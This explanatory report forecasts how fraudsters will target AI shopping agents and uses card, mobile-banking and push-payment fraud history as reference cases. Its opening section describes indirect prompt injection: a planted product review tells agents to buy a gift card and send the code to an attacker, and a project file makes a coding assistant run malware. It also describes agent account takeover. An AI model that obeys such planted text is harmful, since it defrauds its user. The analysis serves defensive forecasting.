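# Forecasting how criminals will adapt when AI agents become the targets of fraud

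## AI agents that spend money, and the criminals who may target them

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes actions for its user. It can browse websites, fill in forms, make bookings, buy things and send money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. In the autumn of 2026, large AI companies began to offer such agents to consumers, so a criminal who wants a shopper's money can now try to fool the agent instead of the shopper. An agent-targeted scam is a fraud in which the criminal deceives or hijacks an AI agent, while the loss falls on its user, a merchant or a bank.

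In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). It remains unclear how fast criminals will move and which weakness they will exploit. But criminals have changed targets before, such as when card payments moved online, when banking moved onto phones, and when people came to rely on search engines. Forecasters can use the records of those changes, but they have to work out which parts apply to agents.

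### How an agent buys something

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a cordless drill for under $150 that arrives by Friday. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, describes how agents work as a loop. The model makes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, runs it, updates its record of the task's progress, and repeats until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

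1. The agent reads the request, along with whatever it has stored about the user, such as an address or a favourite brand. To interfere at this point a criminal needs access to the user's account or to the agent's memory.
2. It searches. The results settle which shops it will ever consider, so a criminal who can push a page up the ranking has done much of the work already.
3. It reads pages. Product descriptions, reviews and sellers' messages all enter the model's working text, where the user's request also sits. Anyone who can post a review can put words there.
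4. It chooses a seller on price, delivery time and ratings. A dishonest seller writes the first two and can buy the third.
5. It pays. A criminal can gain here by being the payee, or by changing the item, the amount or the delivery address.
6. It reports back. "Drill ordered, $89, arrives Thursday" gives the user no reason to look further for several days, and those days are useful to a thief.

Products handle payment differently. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real details (Constantin,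 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase.

A false shop therefore cannot steal the real card number and use it elsewhere, but it can still keep the payment. A fingerprint confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but it doesn't confirm that the shop has a drill to sell. The user is also approving a choice that the agent made from pages the user probably never opened. Even this human check may be temporary. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people to eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or periods. These recorded limits are called a mandate, and a criminal who stayed within them would not have to get past a human.

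### Deceived, hijacked, taken over

The simplest scam aimed at agents is a fake shop. A criminal lists a drill at $89, adds invented reviews, and waits for agents that compare prices. An agent buys the drill, but it never arrives. The same listing might also fool a person, since nothing on it is written specifically for machines. It is unclear whether agents fall for this scam more or less often than people do.

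AI agents vary widely in how well they shop, even when nobody is trying to cheat them. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping challenges, and the models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%. Visa was testing whether a model finds out what the customer needs and declines to buy when nothing fits, so the results don't measure fraud. But they suggest that many bad purchases will involve no criminal, which will make the fraudulent ones harder to identify.

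In prompt injection, the criminal plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. On an honest marketplace, a planted review of the drill might tell AI assistants that the order also requires a $100 gift card, with the code sent to a certain address. If the attack works, the agent briefly serves whoever wrote the review instead of its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. In direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the agent.

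In a hypothetical example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular project. The project's description file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a malicious program, and the assistant follows it. The weakness comes from the design, in which outside material and the user's commands both reach the model as text, and the model does not always keep the two apart. Dehghantanha considers filters and stricter separation helpful but not yet reliable, and advises anyone who builds an agent to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

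A criminal can also take over somebody's agent or impersonate it. With a stolen password, they can log in and have the agent order three drills to another address, and the agent will be working as designed. Agents make a stolen account more valuable because one login may open many others. OpenAI's agents, for instance, can with permission fill in website passwords that the user has saved in a password manager. Alternatively, a criminal can use their own program to pose as a customer's agent when dealing with a shop. Strictly, the shop is then the one deceived, but the case still belongs with agent-targeted scams because it is possible only where shops have begun to accept agents as customers.

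Fraud against AI agents differs from fraud in which AI is the criminal's tool and a human is the victim, as when a criminal clones a young man's voice and phones his mother to ask for bail money. That kind of fraud matters a great deal, but headline figures for "AI fraud" probably count scams like this one, which makes them poor evidence about attacks on agents.

### How many people let an agent pay

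Consumers have had these agents for only a few months. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase exceeds $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, at first required a personal plan costing at least $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its $20 plan worldwide, and American subscribers can have a Dot check out through ChatGPT Wallet if they approve each purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI also suggests tasks that involve money but are not purchases.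 In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television its user has already bought and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request.

Forecasters would most like to know how many people let an agent pay for things, but nobody seems to have measured this well. Osmonbekov doesn't report a count of buyers from Meta. If one in ten of Muse's 10 million users had made a single $200 purchase, the total would be about $200 million, and if one in a hundred had, it would be $20 million. Zuckerberg said that volumes were high enough for Meta to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits, but that could be true with either total.

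Sellers and card networks cannot yet fill the gap in the data. Retailers see agents visiting but cannot connect the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). In *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, written after Visa's October earnings call, Hobart-Williams (2026) still described purchases by agents as limited. Visa had earlier predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, when it and its partners had completed hundreds of controlled purchases. The prediction may well turn out right, but nobody can check it without a published count.

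That leaves surveys, and their results differ widely. NMI, a payments company, asked 1,000 American adults and found that 11% had completed a purchase using AI, The Paypers reported. Omnisend, a marketing software company, found that 38% of consumers had bought something directly inside ChatGPT, according to HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* (2026). A purchase inside ChatGPT is a purchase using AI, so both figures can't be true of the same population. NMI's looks more believable because it is consistent with another result from the same survey, in which 84% had never given an AI tool their payment details, so at most 16% had. Eleven percent of American adults is close to 30 million people, but many of them probably took a chatbot's advice and then paid for the item themselves.

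Questions about willingness are no more useful, because the answers seem to depend on the wording. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January and found that willingness to let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for cheap things like household supplies. Practical Ecommerce reported that in a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 27% of respondents born between 1997 and 2012 would let an agent choose and buy without approval. These answers are also only statements about what people would do, and several were given before Muse existed.

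Far more people let AI influence what they buy but make the payment themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that nearly 50 million American adults begin their product research with AI, and that 83% of those who used it for such research changed at least one decision about price, brand, product or retailer. A false shop needs only that influence, while a hijacked payment requires an agent that can pay, so more people will probably be exposed to false shops, at least for now.

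Who is exposed also depends on where agents work and which businesses admit them. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security firm Bugcrowd, says in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that most agents currently work inside companies, not for consumers. Some large businesses block agents, and Constantin lists Amazon, United Airlines, Schwab and JPMorgan among them. Blocking protects those firms but may push agents towards smaller sellers, among whom a fake shop is harder to spot. Walmart and Shopify are instead working with Meta on a standard for how agents deal with businesses.

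### The market that would supply the attacks

Large-scale fraud is rarely the work of one person. The people who run a scam buy what they need from specialist suppliers. Some suppliers steal data, by breaking into companies or setting up fake login pages, and sell card numbers and passwords in bulk. Programmers write the fake pages and malicious software and rent them out, often with customer support. Others sell traffic, meaning a supply of victims obtained through spam, advertisements or manipulated search results. Somebody must then handle cash-out, which means turning stolen access or diverted payments into money the criminal can keep. This may involve gift cards, cryptocurrency, recruits who pass money through their own bank accounts, or people who receive and forward stolen goods.

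Thieves sell working card numbers instead of using them mostly because stolen data quickly loses its value. A thief with 100,000 card numbers who can place 50 fraudulent orders a day would need more than five years to use them all, and banks will have cancelled most of the cards within weeks. Selling them all at once for a few dollars each is more profitable. Programmers sell their fraud tools because a tool takes effort to write only once and can be copied for free, so they earn more by supplying more scammers. Selling also keeps them further from the victim, and so from the police, who start their investigations with the victim.

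Criminals cheat each other, and a buyer cannot sue when stolen card numbers turn out not to work. Criminal forums deal with this much as legal marketplaces do, with seller ratings and administrators who hold the buyer's money until the goods are shown to work. The system is imperfect, but it works well enough for a newcomer to run a scam without knowing how to do most of it.

This means very few criminals need to understand prompt injection to defraud agents. One who finds wording that works on a popular agent can sell it, and buyers need only paste it into a page. Most of the trade could also stay as it is. Toolmakers would need new products, and traffic sellers would need to attract software as well as people, but diverted payments would still have to be turned into spendable money, and the people who do that are already in business. If this cash-out step is the bottleneck, new attacks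 alone will add less fraud than one might fear.

### Why past shifts can guide a forecast

Predicting where criminals will look for money is more promising than predicting the particular tricks they will invent next year, which nobody can do. Criminals look for money in response to incentives that outsiders can partly observe.

Much of the reasoning about how criminals will adapt depends on displacement, the movement of crime to another target, method or place when one becomes harder to attack. If new cars get stronger locks, for example, thieves may steal older ones instead. Displacement is usually partial, because some thieves give up and others lack the skills for the new target, so it would be wrong to assume that all the losses a defence prevents will reappear elsewhere. Agents could also attract fraud without any displacement, because they are easy to cheat.

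Liability rules affect fraud, as do technical defences. A liability shift is a rule change that moves the cost of fraud from one party to another, for example from a bank to a shop. The party that now pays gains a reason to spend on defence and the other loses one, which affects criminals' choices. Who should be liable when AI agents are involved is unsettled, even in public opinion. When asked whom they would blame for an unwanted purchase by an AI tool, 62% of NMI's respondents named the AI provider, 34% the retailer and 24% the payments provider, The Paypers reported.

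To turn such mechanisms into a numerical estimate, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate. For example, someone predicting how long a kitchen renovation will take does better to start with how long other people's took than with the builder's plan, and then adjust for what is unusual about this kitchen. For attacks on agents, the class would include earlier cases in which a new way of paying, banking or finding things reached millions of people. For each case, a forecaster can record how long it took for fraud to become large, how large it became, and what slowed it.

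This method has considerable weaknesses. There are only a handful of cases, so the starting estimate will be wide. The sample is also biased, because people write histories of the technologies that criminals exploited and forget the ones criminals ignored, which tends to make fraud look more inevitable than it was. And agents differ from earlier targets, because a provider can change its agent's software for every user within hours, while replacing a country's bank cards takes years. These are reasons to adjust and widen the estimate, but past cases are still a better source for it than intuition about a technology a few months old.

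## How card fraud moved online after chip cards

Card payments have the fullest records of any past case, because banks in several countries have counted card fraud by type for more than twenty years. During that time, banks added chips that made cards much harder to copy, and shoppers began typing card numbers into websites. Criminals followed the shoppers online and also took copied cards to countries that still accepted them. The figures leave no doubt that fraud moved, but it is harder to tell how much of it moved online because of chips and how much would have moved there anyway.

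### What a chip protects

The magnetic stripe on an old card holds the card number, the expiry date and a check code, and these never change. A criminal who reads the stripe can write the same data onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Criminals collected the data by hiding readers in the card slots of cash machines and ticket machines.

A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. At each payment the terminal sends the chip the amount and an unpredictable number. The chip uses its key to calculate a code from them, and the bank calculates the code itself and checks that the two match. A thief who records the exchange gets a code that won't work for another purchase. In Britain the customer also types in a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use.

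On an ordinary website, the buyer types the card number, the expiry date and the three digits on the back, without using the chip. Those details are the same for every purchase, so anyone who gets them from a fake login page or a shop's hacked database can use them again. Card-not-present fraud is the use of stolen card details where nobody checks a physical card. It happens mostly online, but also by phone and post.

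Banks also left the stripe on chip cards so that customers could pay in countries without chip terminals. That gave criminals a second way around the chip.

### Britain after 2004

British banks introduced chip and PIN in 2004, and criminals reacted within about a year. Losses from card-not-present fraud rose 29%, from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, according to Pinsent Masons' *chip and pin sends card fraud online in the uk*. APACS, then the trade association for British payments, attributed fraud's move online to the success of the chip.

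The yearly figures below come from Electronic Payments International for 2004 to 2008, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* for 2009 and 2010, and the banking trade body UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* for selected later years.

| Year | Card-not-present losses (£m) | Counterfeit card losses (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150.8 | 129.7 |
| 2005 | 183.2 | 96.8 |
| 2006 | 212.7 | 98.6 |
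| 2007 | 290.5 | 144.3 |
| 2008 | 328.4 | 169.8 |
| 2009 | 266.4 | 80.9 |
| 2010 | 226.9 | 47.6 |
| 2016 | 432.3 | 36.9 |
| 2018 | 506.4 | 16.3 |
| 2021 | 412.5 | 4.7 |
| 2023 | 360.5 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 423.5 | 4.7 |

Counterfeit losses on British cards were low in 2006, but by 2008 they were higher than before the chip, because criminals were copying the cards' stripes and using the copies abroad. Losses abroad on British cards rose 77% in 2007 to £207.6 million, and were highest in the United States, which had barely begun to use chips (Fashion Capital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008)). After 2008, counterfeit fraud halved in a single year and kept falling, which UK Finance attributes to the chip and its spread to other countries.

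Card-not-present losses also fell after 2008. Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode, which added a check when people paid online, probably helped. The industry was by then pressing shops and cardholders to adopt them. But by 2018 losses had reached a new high.

Card fraud as a whole fell as a share of spending on British cards, from 0.141% in 2004 to 0.095% in 2006, according to Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*. The share rose to 0.12% in 2008, as The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reported, but fell to 0.057% by 2025. So criminals found other targets, but these did not make up for everything they lost in the shops.

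### Displacement or more shopping?

Online fraud losses would have grown even without chip cards, because people were buying more online. British online sales rose almost tenfold between 2000 and 2007, from £3.5 billion to £34 billion, while card-not-present fraud rose only fourfold (American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*). Fraud therefore fell relative to online spending during the years when chip cards were supposed to be driving it online. Chip cards may still have pushed some fraud online, since the rate might have fallen even faster without them. The comparison is also loose, because the fraud figure includes phone and mail orders and the sales figure doesn't.

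A better test is whether losses grew faster after chip cards arrived. ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports a rise of 243% between 2001 and 2008, which puts losses in 2001 at about £96 million. Losses therefore grew by about 16% a year until 2004 and about 21% a year from then to 2008. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about £276 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. This suggests that displacement accounts for about £50 million of the £178 million rise from 2004 to 2008, or a little under a third. The estimate is crude, because three years is a short baseline and some chip cards were already in use in 2004.

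Fraud losses at British retailers fell by £146.7 million between 2004 and 2006, according to an abstract published by NCJRS, a reference service of the US Justice Department. Card-not-present losses rose by £62 million over the same period. Even if chip cards caused that entire rise, it offset less than half of the fall in retailers' losses, though some of the remaining fraud reappeared abroad.

The United States made the change a decade later and all at once, which should make the effect easier to see. On 1 October 2015, American card networks shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops from the bank that issued the card to any merchant without a chip terminal. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016 using the Federal Reserve's survey of card networks.

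| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| In-person fraud per $100 spent | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Remote fraud per $100 spent | about 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents |

The remote fraud rate for 2015 follows from the survey's other totals and rates. Those totals also imply that remote spending grew by about 11% while remote fraud grew by 34%, so higher spending can't fully explain the rise in fraud. If the remote fraud rate had stayed at its 2015 level, remote fraud in 2016 would have been about $3.8 billion. It was about $0.8 billion higher, and in-person fraud fell by almost exactly that amount.

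The remote fraud rate was already climbing before the shift to chip cards, so its later rise doesn't show that all the fraud the chip stopped moved online. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that card-not-present fraud on debit cards rose from 9.9 cents per $100 in 2012 to 16.3 cents in 2015, or about 2 cents a year. If remote fraud on all cards was on a similar path, about two-thirds of the jump in 2016 would have happened anyway, and displacement would account for about a third, much the same as in Britain.

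The two calculations may agree by coincidence. Neither has a comparison group of similar cardholders whose banks kept the stripe, and the American one covers only two years. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, examined a narrower question, the effect of the 2015 rule on chargebacks, which are payments that banks reverse at a merchant's expense. A forecaster could start by assuming that displacement accounts for a third of the growth in the new channel, but the true share could be anything from almost none to most of it.

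Counterfeit fraud also lasted longer than the drop in 2016 suggests. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) tracked fraud on American debit cards over a longer period. On networks that approve and collect a payment in a single message, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 4.4 cents in 2017, before falling to 1.7 cents in 2021. It did not decline on networks that use a separate message for each step.

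Some criminals seem to have hurried to commit fraud before a deadline they knew about. In 2015, counterfeit fraud on Australian cards rose 77% abroad but fell 10% at home. AusPayNet's *Australian payments fraud details and data 2016* (2016) attributes most of the rise to criminals rushing to use fake cards at American shops before the shops stopped accepting magnetic stripes. An announced defence can therefore increase losses before it reduces them.

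### Who paid, and what they built

Banks knew in 2004 that the chip would not protect online payments. They built it anyway, probably in part because they usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copied card in a shop. Merchants usually bore the loss when a criminal used a stolen card number online. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, points out that banks are few and influential while online merchants are many and scattered. This may explain why the industry spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN and responded much less forcefully to online fraud. The size of the losses may have mattered too, since counterfeit, lost and stolen cards together cost £244 million in 2004, compared with £151 million for card-not-present fraud.

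The American rule used the same incentive. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can reverse it and take the money back from the merchant, a process called a chargeback. After October 2015, a shop that swiped the stripe of a counterfeited chip card could receive a chargeback for fraud that the bank would previously have covered, which gave shops a reason to buy chip terminals. Online merchants, who already bore most of their own fraud losses, got no new help.

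The incentive took time to work. The networks had announced the date in 2011 and 2012, according to the Kansas City Fed. But the Federal Reserve reported that only 2% of American in-person card payments used a chip in 2015, compared with 97% in Europe. In many other countries, governments had pushed through the switch to chip cards. But card issuers' share of American debit fraud losses did fall, from 58% in 2015 to 42% later, while merchants' share rose, according to Rippleshot's *Fed Report Shares Data On Issuer Debit Card Fraud Losses*.

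### Codes for online payments

Europe eventually introduced strong customer authentication to protect online payments. It legally requires payers to prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also produce a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The typed card number alone is then no longer enough, much as the stripe alone was no longer enough in a shop with a chip terminal.

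Online and other card-not-present payments made up half the value of European card fraud in 2010 (European Central Bank, *Report on card fraud*, 2012) and about 84% in 2020. Banks and merchants had to apply the new checks by the end of 2020. In 2021, card-not-present fraud fell 12% to €1.28 billion, even though total card spending rose 12% (European Central Bank, *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*). The pandemic distorted both years, so the drop alone is not strong evidence that the checks worked. Stronger evidence is that card-not-present fraud fell at merchants inside Europe's common payments area, where the checks were required, and rose at merchants outside it.

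French banks had used chips since the early 1990s, so French data don't allow a clean comparison of fraud before and after the chip, but they do show how online fraud has changed recently. The fraud rate on internet card payments fell by half between 2020 and 2025, to 0.124% of spending, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the OSMP, the payment security observatory attached to the Banque de France. Most of the fall came by 2023, when the rate was 0.160% (OSMP, 2025). The rate barely moved in 2024, at 0.155%, then fell by a fifth in 2025, after the observatory had targeted the payments that still escaped the checks.

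There were many of those, because the law allows exemptions for small amounts, trusted payees and payments that look safe, and does not cover payments that a merchant starts, such as a subscription renewal. The slides of Beau and Lasalle (2026), in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, break down the fraud on French cards in 2025:

| Type of remote card payment | Fraud per €100,000 spent |
|---|---|
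| Strongly authenticated | €83 |
| Exempt, but sent through the standard security system | €52 |
| Exempt and sent outside that system | €305 |
| Started by the merchant | €222 |
| Phone or mail order | €322 |

Fraud was concentrated where the checks were missing. But the €52 figure shows why the table doesn't measure what authentication achieves. Within the standard system, called 3-D Secure, payments that skipped the check had less fraud than payments that were checked, because banks exempt the safest ones. They choose carefully because the bank or payment company that skips the check has to cover any unauthorised payment.

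Criminals could also exploit card payments to merchants outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require the check. In 2024, these payments had about seventeen times the fraud rate of domestic ones, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

Criminals also learned to get the codes. They phone or message a cardholder, pose as the bank and ask for the one-time code that has just arrived. The code lets them make one purchase, or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone and keep spending. Britain enforced strong authentication from March 2022. Card-not-present losses there fell to £360.5 million in 2023 but rose to £423.5 million in 2025, above their 2021 level. The consumer group Which? concludes that the checks only "briefly deterred" card fraudsters.

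That verdict is a little harsh, because criminals now make much less from each fraud. The average British card-not-present case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance believes the codes drove the average down. If criminals have to trick a person for each card, they need cheap ways of tricking many people. Forecasts that track only total losses would miss this shift to smaller, more frequent frauds.

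Turning a stolen card into cash takes some ingenuity too. In one scheme that UK Finance describes, a criminal advertises a discounted product on a fake social media profile. When someone orders it, the criminal uses a stolen card to buy the product from an honest shop, has it sent to the buyer and keeps the buyer's money.

Defenders can close such gaps once they find them. French banks began requiring strong authentication to add a card to a phone, and the fraud rate on mobile payments fell 43% in 2025. Meanwhile, criminals in France have turned to persuading victims to make bank transfers.

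### How long each step took

Nobody seems to have measured how soon online card fraud followed the first web shops. The gap was probably short, because criminals already knew how to use stolen card numbers for phone and mail orders when shops began to take cards over the web in the mid-1990s.

Organised fraud is easier to date. Large forums for trading stolen card numbers appeared about six or seven years after web shopping began, with CarderPlanet in 2001 and ShadowCrew in 2002. By then Britain was already losing nearly £100 million a year to card-not-present fraud, so a forecaster who waited for an organised market before giving a warning would have been late.

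Countries' loss rates peaked at very different times. In France, fraud on domestic internet payments reached 0.341% of spending in 2011 and fell the next year for the first time since 2008, according to Progeasy (2013), a blog that reposted news of the central bank's figures. The peak came about fifteen years after web shopping began, and by 2025 the rate was 0.066%. In Britain, the comparison with online sales suggests the rate was already falling between 2000 and 2007. In the United States, it was still rising in 2016.

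Criminals responded to new defences much faster. British card-not-present losses jumped within a year of the chip's arrival, and the American remote fraud rate rose in the first full year after the liability shift. After Britain enforced strong authentication, losses took about two years to start rising again. Criminals probably moved quickly after the chip because online card fraud already worked and they only had to do more of it. Getting around the authentication codes took longer because they had to learn to deceive cardholders one at a time.

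Based on this case alone, a forecaster might expect criminals to take about a year to move to a method they already know, two years to get around a new check, and five to ten years to form a specialised trade around an unfamiliar channel. The loss rate could peak anywhere from five to more than twenty years after the channel opens. These ranges come from a few countries that share card networks and, to some extent, criminals, so the evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests.

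## How fraud followed people into mobile banking and instant payments

A criminal with a stolen card number usually has to buy goods and resell them. A criminal who gets into a bank account can transfer the money directly, so online banking attracted thieves early. At first they needed only a password. As banks added checks, criminals also needed a code, then control of the customer's phone, and now they often need the customer to make the payment.

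### Codes by text message

Criminals could collect passwords with fake login pages, so during the 2000s many banks began to text customers a one-time code that they had to enter along with their password. A thief then also needed the customer's phone or access to its text messages.

In SIM swapping, a criminal contacts the victim's mobile company, poses as the victim, claims to have lost the phone, and asks to move the number to a new SIM card. If the company agrees, the victim's phone loses its signal and the bank's codes go to the criminal. The bank or its customer bears the loss, even though the mobile company made the mistake. Americans reported more than $68 million in losses from SIM swapping to the FBI in 2021, compared with about $12 million in the previous three years combined. The method works on only one number at a time, so it best suits criminals who have already picked a rich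 victim.

Malicious software on the phone can reach far more people. In 2012, criminals used an attack that researchers named Eurograbber to steal an estimated €36 million from about 30,000 European bank customers. It infected the customer's computer and then the phone, and forwarded the bank's codes to the criminals. At the time, many phone criminals made money more simply, by making infected phones text premium-rate numbers they owned. But *Enter Sandbox* (2014), a comparison of tools for analysing malicious Android apps, describes apps that could also secretly intercept incoming texts and forward them.

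Later malware steals the password too. It waits until the owner opens the bank's app, then draws a false login screen over the real one. The owner types the password into the false screen, the criminal uses it to log in, and the malware reads the code when it arrives.

Banks responded by moving approval into their own apps, and Europe's rules on strong customer authentication sped this up. The app keeps a secret key on the phone, as a chip does on a card. It shows the payee and the amount, and the customer approves with a fingerprint or a PIN. Taking over the customer's phone number no longer lets a criminal approve payments, unless the bank still accepts a texted code to set up the app on a new phone.

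Losses suggest that this helped. Unauthorised fraud through British internet and mobile banking, in which the criminal makes the transfer, fell from £181 million in 2020 to £97 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. The mobile banking part of that total grew from £5.7 million in 2016 to £49 million in 2024, then fell for the first time, to £43.9 million. Much of the growth came from customers moving from browsers to apps. Better evidence comes from open banking, in which a customer starts a payment on another company's site and approves it with their bank. Open Banking (2026), the organisation that oversees the British system, reports less fraud when customers approve payments in the bank's app than in a browser, though fraud in the app is growing faster.

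### Phone malware for rent

If a bank trusts a customer's phone, a criminal can try to take control of it. Android's accessibility services can read the screen and press buttons for people who find that difficult. Malware with the same permission can open the bank's app and make a payment. The payment comes from the customer's usual device, so the bank has less reason to suspect fraud.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several such programs for rent, mostly at a few hundred dollars a month. iVerify, a mobile security firm, found complete kits from $300 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Malware-as-a-service turns Android hacking into a plug-and-play business* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that a program called Fantasy Hub cost $200 a week, $500 a month or $4,500 a year. The average British mobile banking fraud in 2025 took about £1,740, so one success could cover several months'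 rent, before the criminal pays whoever moves the money.

SecurityWeek reported that another program, Albiriox, was offered for rent in October 2025 at $650 a month, rising to $720 later that month. It targeted more than 400 banking, payment and cryptocurrency apps. One early campaign spread it in Austria through a fake app for the supermarket chain Penny. According to ThaiCERT's *New Android Malware “Albiriox” Developed by Russian Cybercriminal Group* (2025), its remote control already worked while its fake login screens were still unfinished. Its developers evidently thought that criminals would pay for control of the phone even without a reliable way to steal passwords.

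Criminals need little skill to use RedWing, rentable Android spyware that the security firm Zimperium (2026) reported in July 2026. It appears to be a new version of Oblivion, a program that rented for $300 a month, and comes with how-to videos and discounts for referring other criminals, according to The Hacker News (2026). An automated account on the messaging service Telegram builds each buyer a custom app. *Telegram-Hosted RedWing Malware Lets Anyone Rent Android Spyware Tools* (Paganini, 2026) reports that RedWing targeted 82 institutions, many of them Russian. The spyware also diverts the victim's incoming calls to the criminal, so a bank that phones to check a payment may reach the thief.

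The operators of the RedWing malware can add false screens for another bank from a control panel, without changing the app on victims' phones. Because targets are so easy to add, a long target list is not evidence of large losses. The number in the title of ThaiCERT's *Four New Android Malware Families Target Over 800 Banking Apps Worldwide* (2026) is less alarming for the same reason.

RedWing exploits no flaw in Android, so the victim still has to install an app from outside the official store and approve its permissions. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026) tested Asian banking apps against an attack that runs the bank's app inside another app and disables the bank app's defences. Even in this attack, the attacker must persuade the user to switch on the accessibility permission.

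It is hard to tell whether malware is becoming a more common means of fraud. The security firm Kaspersky counted 56% more banking malware attacks on Android phones in 2025 than in 2024, and 255,090 new installation files for such malware, according to Dawn's *Mobile banking cyberattacks rise by 56pc in 2025* (2026). But BioCatch, which monitors fraud for British banks, writes in UK Finance's report that malware and remote access have declined in Britain, while scams that manipulate the customer have grown. Both could be right, since Kaspersky's worldwide count includes many attacks that fail. If a criminal has to persuade the customer anyway, asking for a payment can be simpler than asking them to install an app.

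### Persuading the customer to pay

In authorised payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. In Britain it is called authorised push payment fraud, because the customer "pushes" money out of their account. A caller may pose as the bank and tell the customer to move their savings to a "safe account", or a seller may take payment for a car that doesn't exist. Because the customer uses their own password, phone and fingerprint, the bank can see that the right person is paying and has less reason to suspect fraud.

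Instant payments leave fraud victims little time to undo a payment. British banks have offered them since 2008 through the Faster Payments system, which usually delivers money within seconds. A criminal can then move the money through several accounts before the victim becomes suspicious.

UK Finance has comparable figures only from 2020. It distinguishes between scams that divert money from the intended payee, including those in which a criminal poses as the bank, and scams in which the intended payee receives the money but is dishonest.

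| Year | Diverted payments (£m) | Dishonest payees (£m) | Share of all losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 | 201 | 42% |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 44% |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 59% |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 62% |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 56% |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 61% |

The total was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, but the types of scam changed more. Payee name checks probably contributed to that change. Until 2020, a British customer could type "Smith & Co Solicitors" above a criminal's account number and the bank would ignore the name. The largest banks then began to compare it with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if the two didn't match. This makes it harder for a criminal to trick a house buyer by sending false account details in the solicitor's name.

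Even with the name check in place, losses from diverted payments rose by 29% in 2021, perhaps because a customer can ignore the warning and a persuasive caller can explain it away. Losses then halved over four years, but banks also improved their warnings and ran public campaigns during that time, so the name check can't account for all of the decline.

Checking the payee's name offers almost no protection against a dishonest payee. A fake investment firm can give the real name on its account, and the check will confirm it. Losses of this kind more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Some of the recent rise reflects older crimes, since victims of investment scams can take a year or more to realise they have been defrauded.

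### Making banks refund the victims

Until 7 October 2024, many British banks refunded customers who were tricked into sending money to criminals under a voluntary code, with varying results. Since then, banks have had to refund most people who lose money this way through Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. Very small businesses and charities are also eligible. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gave receiving banks a reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

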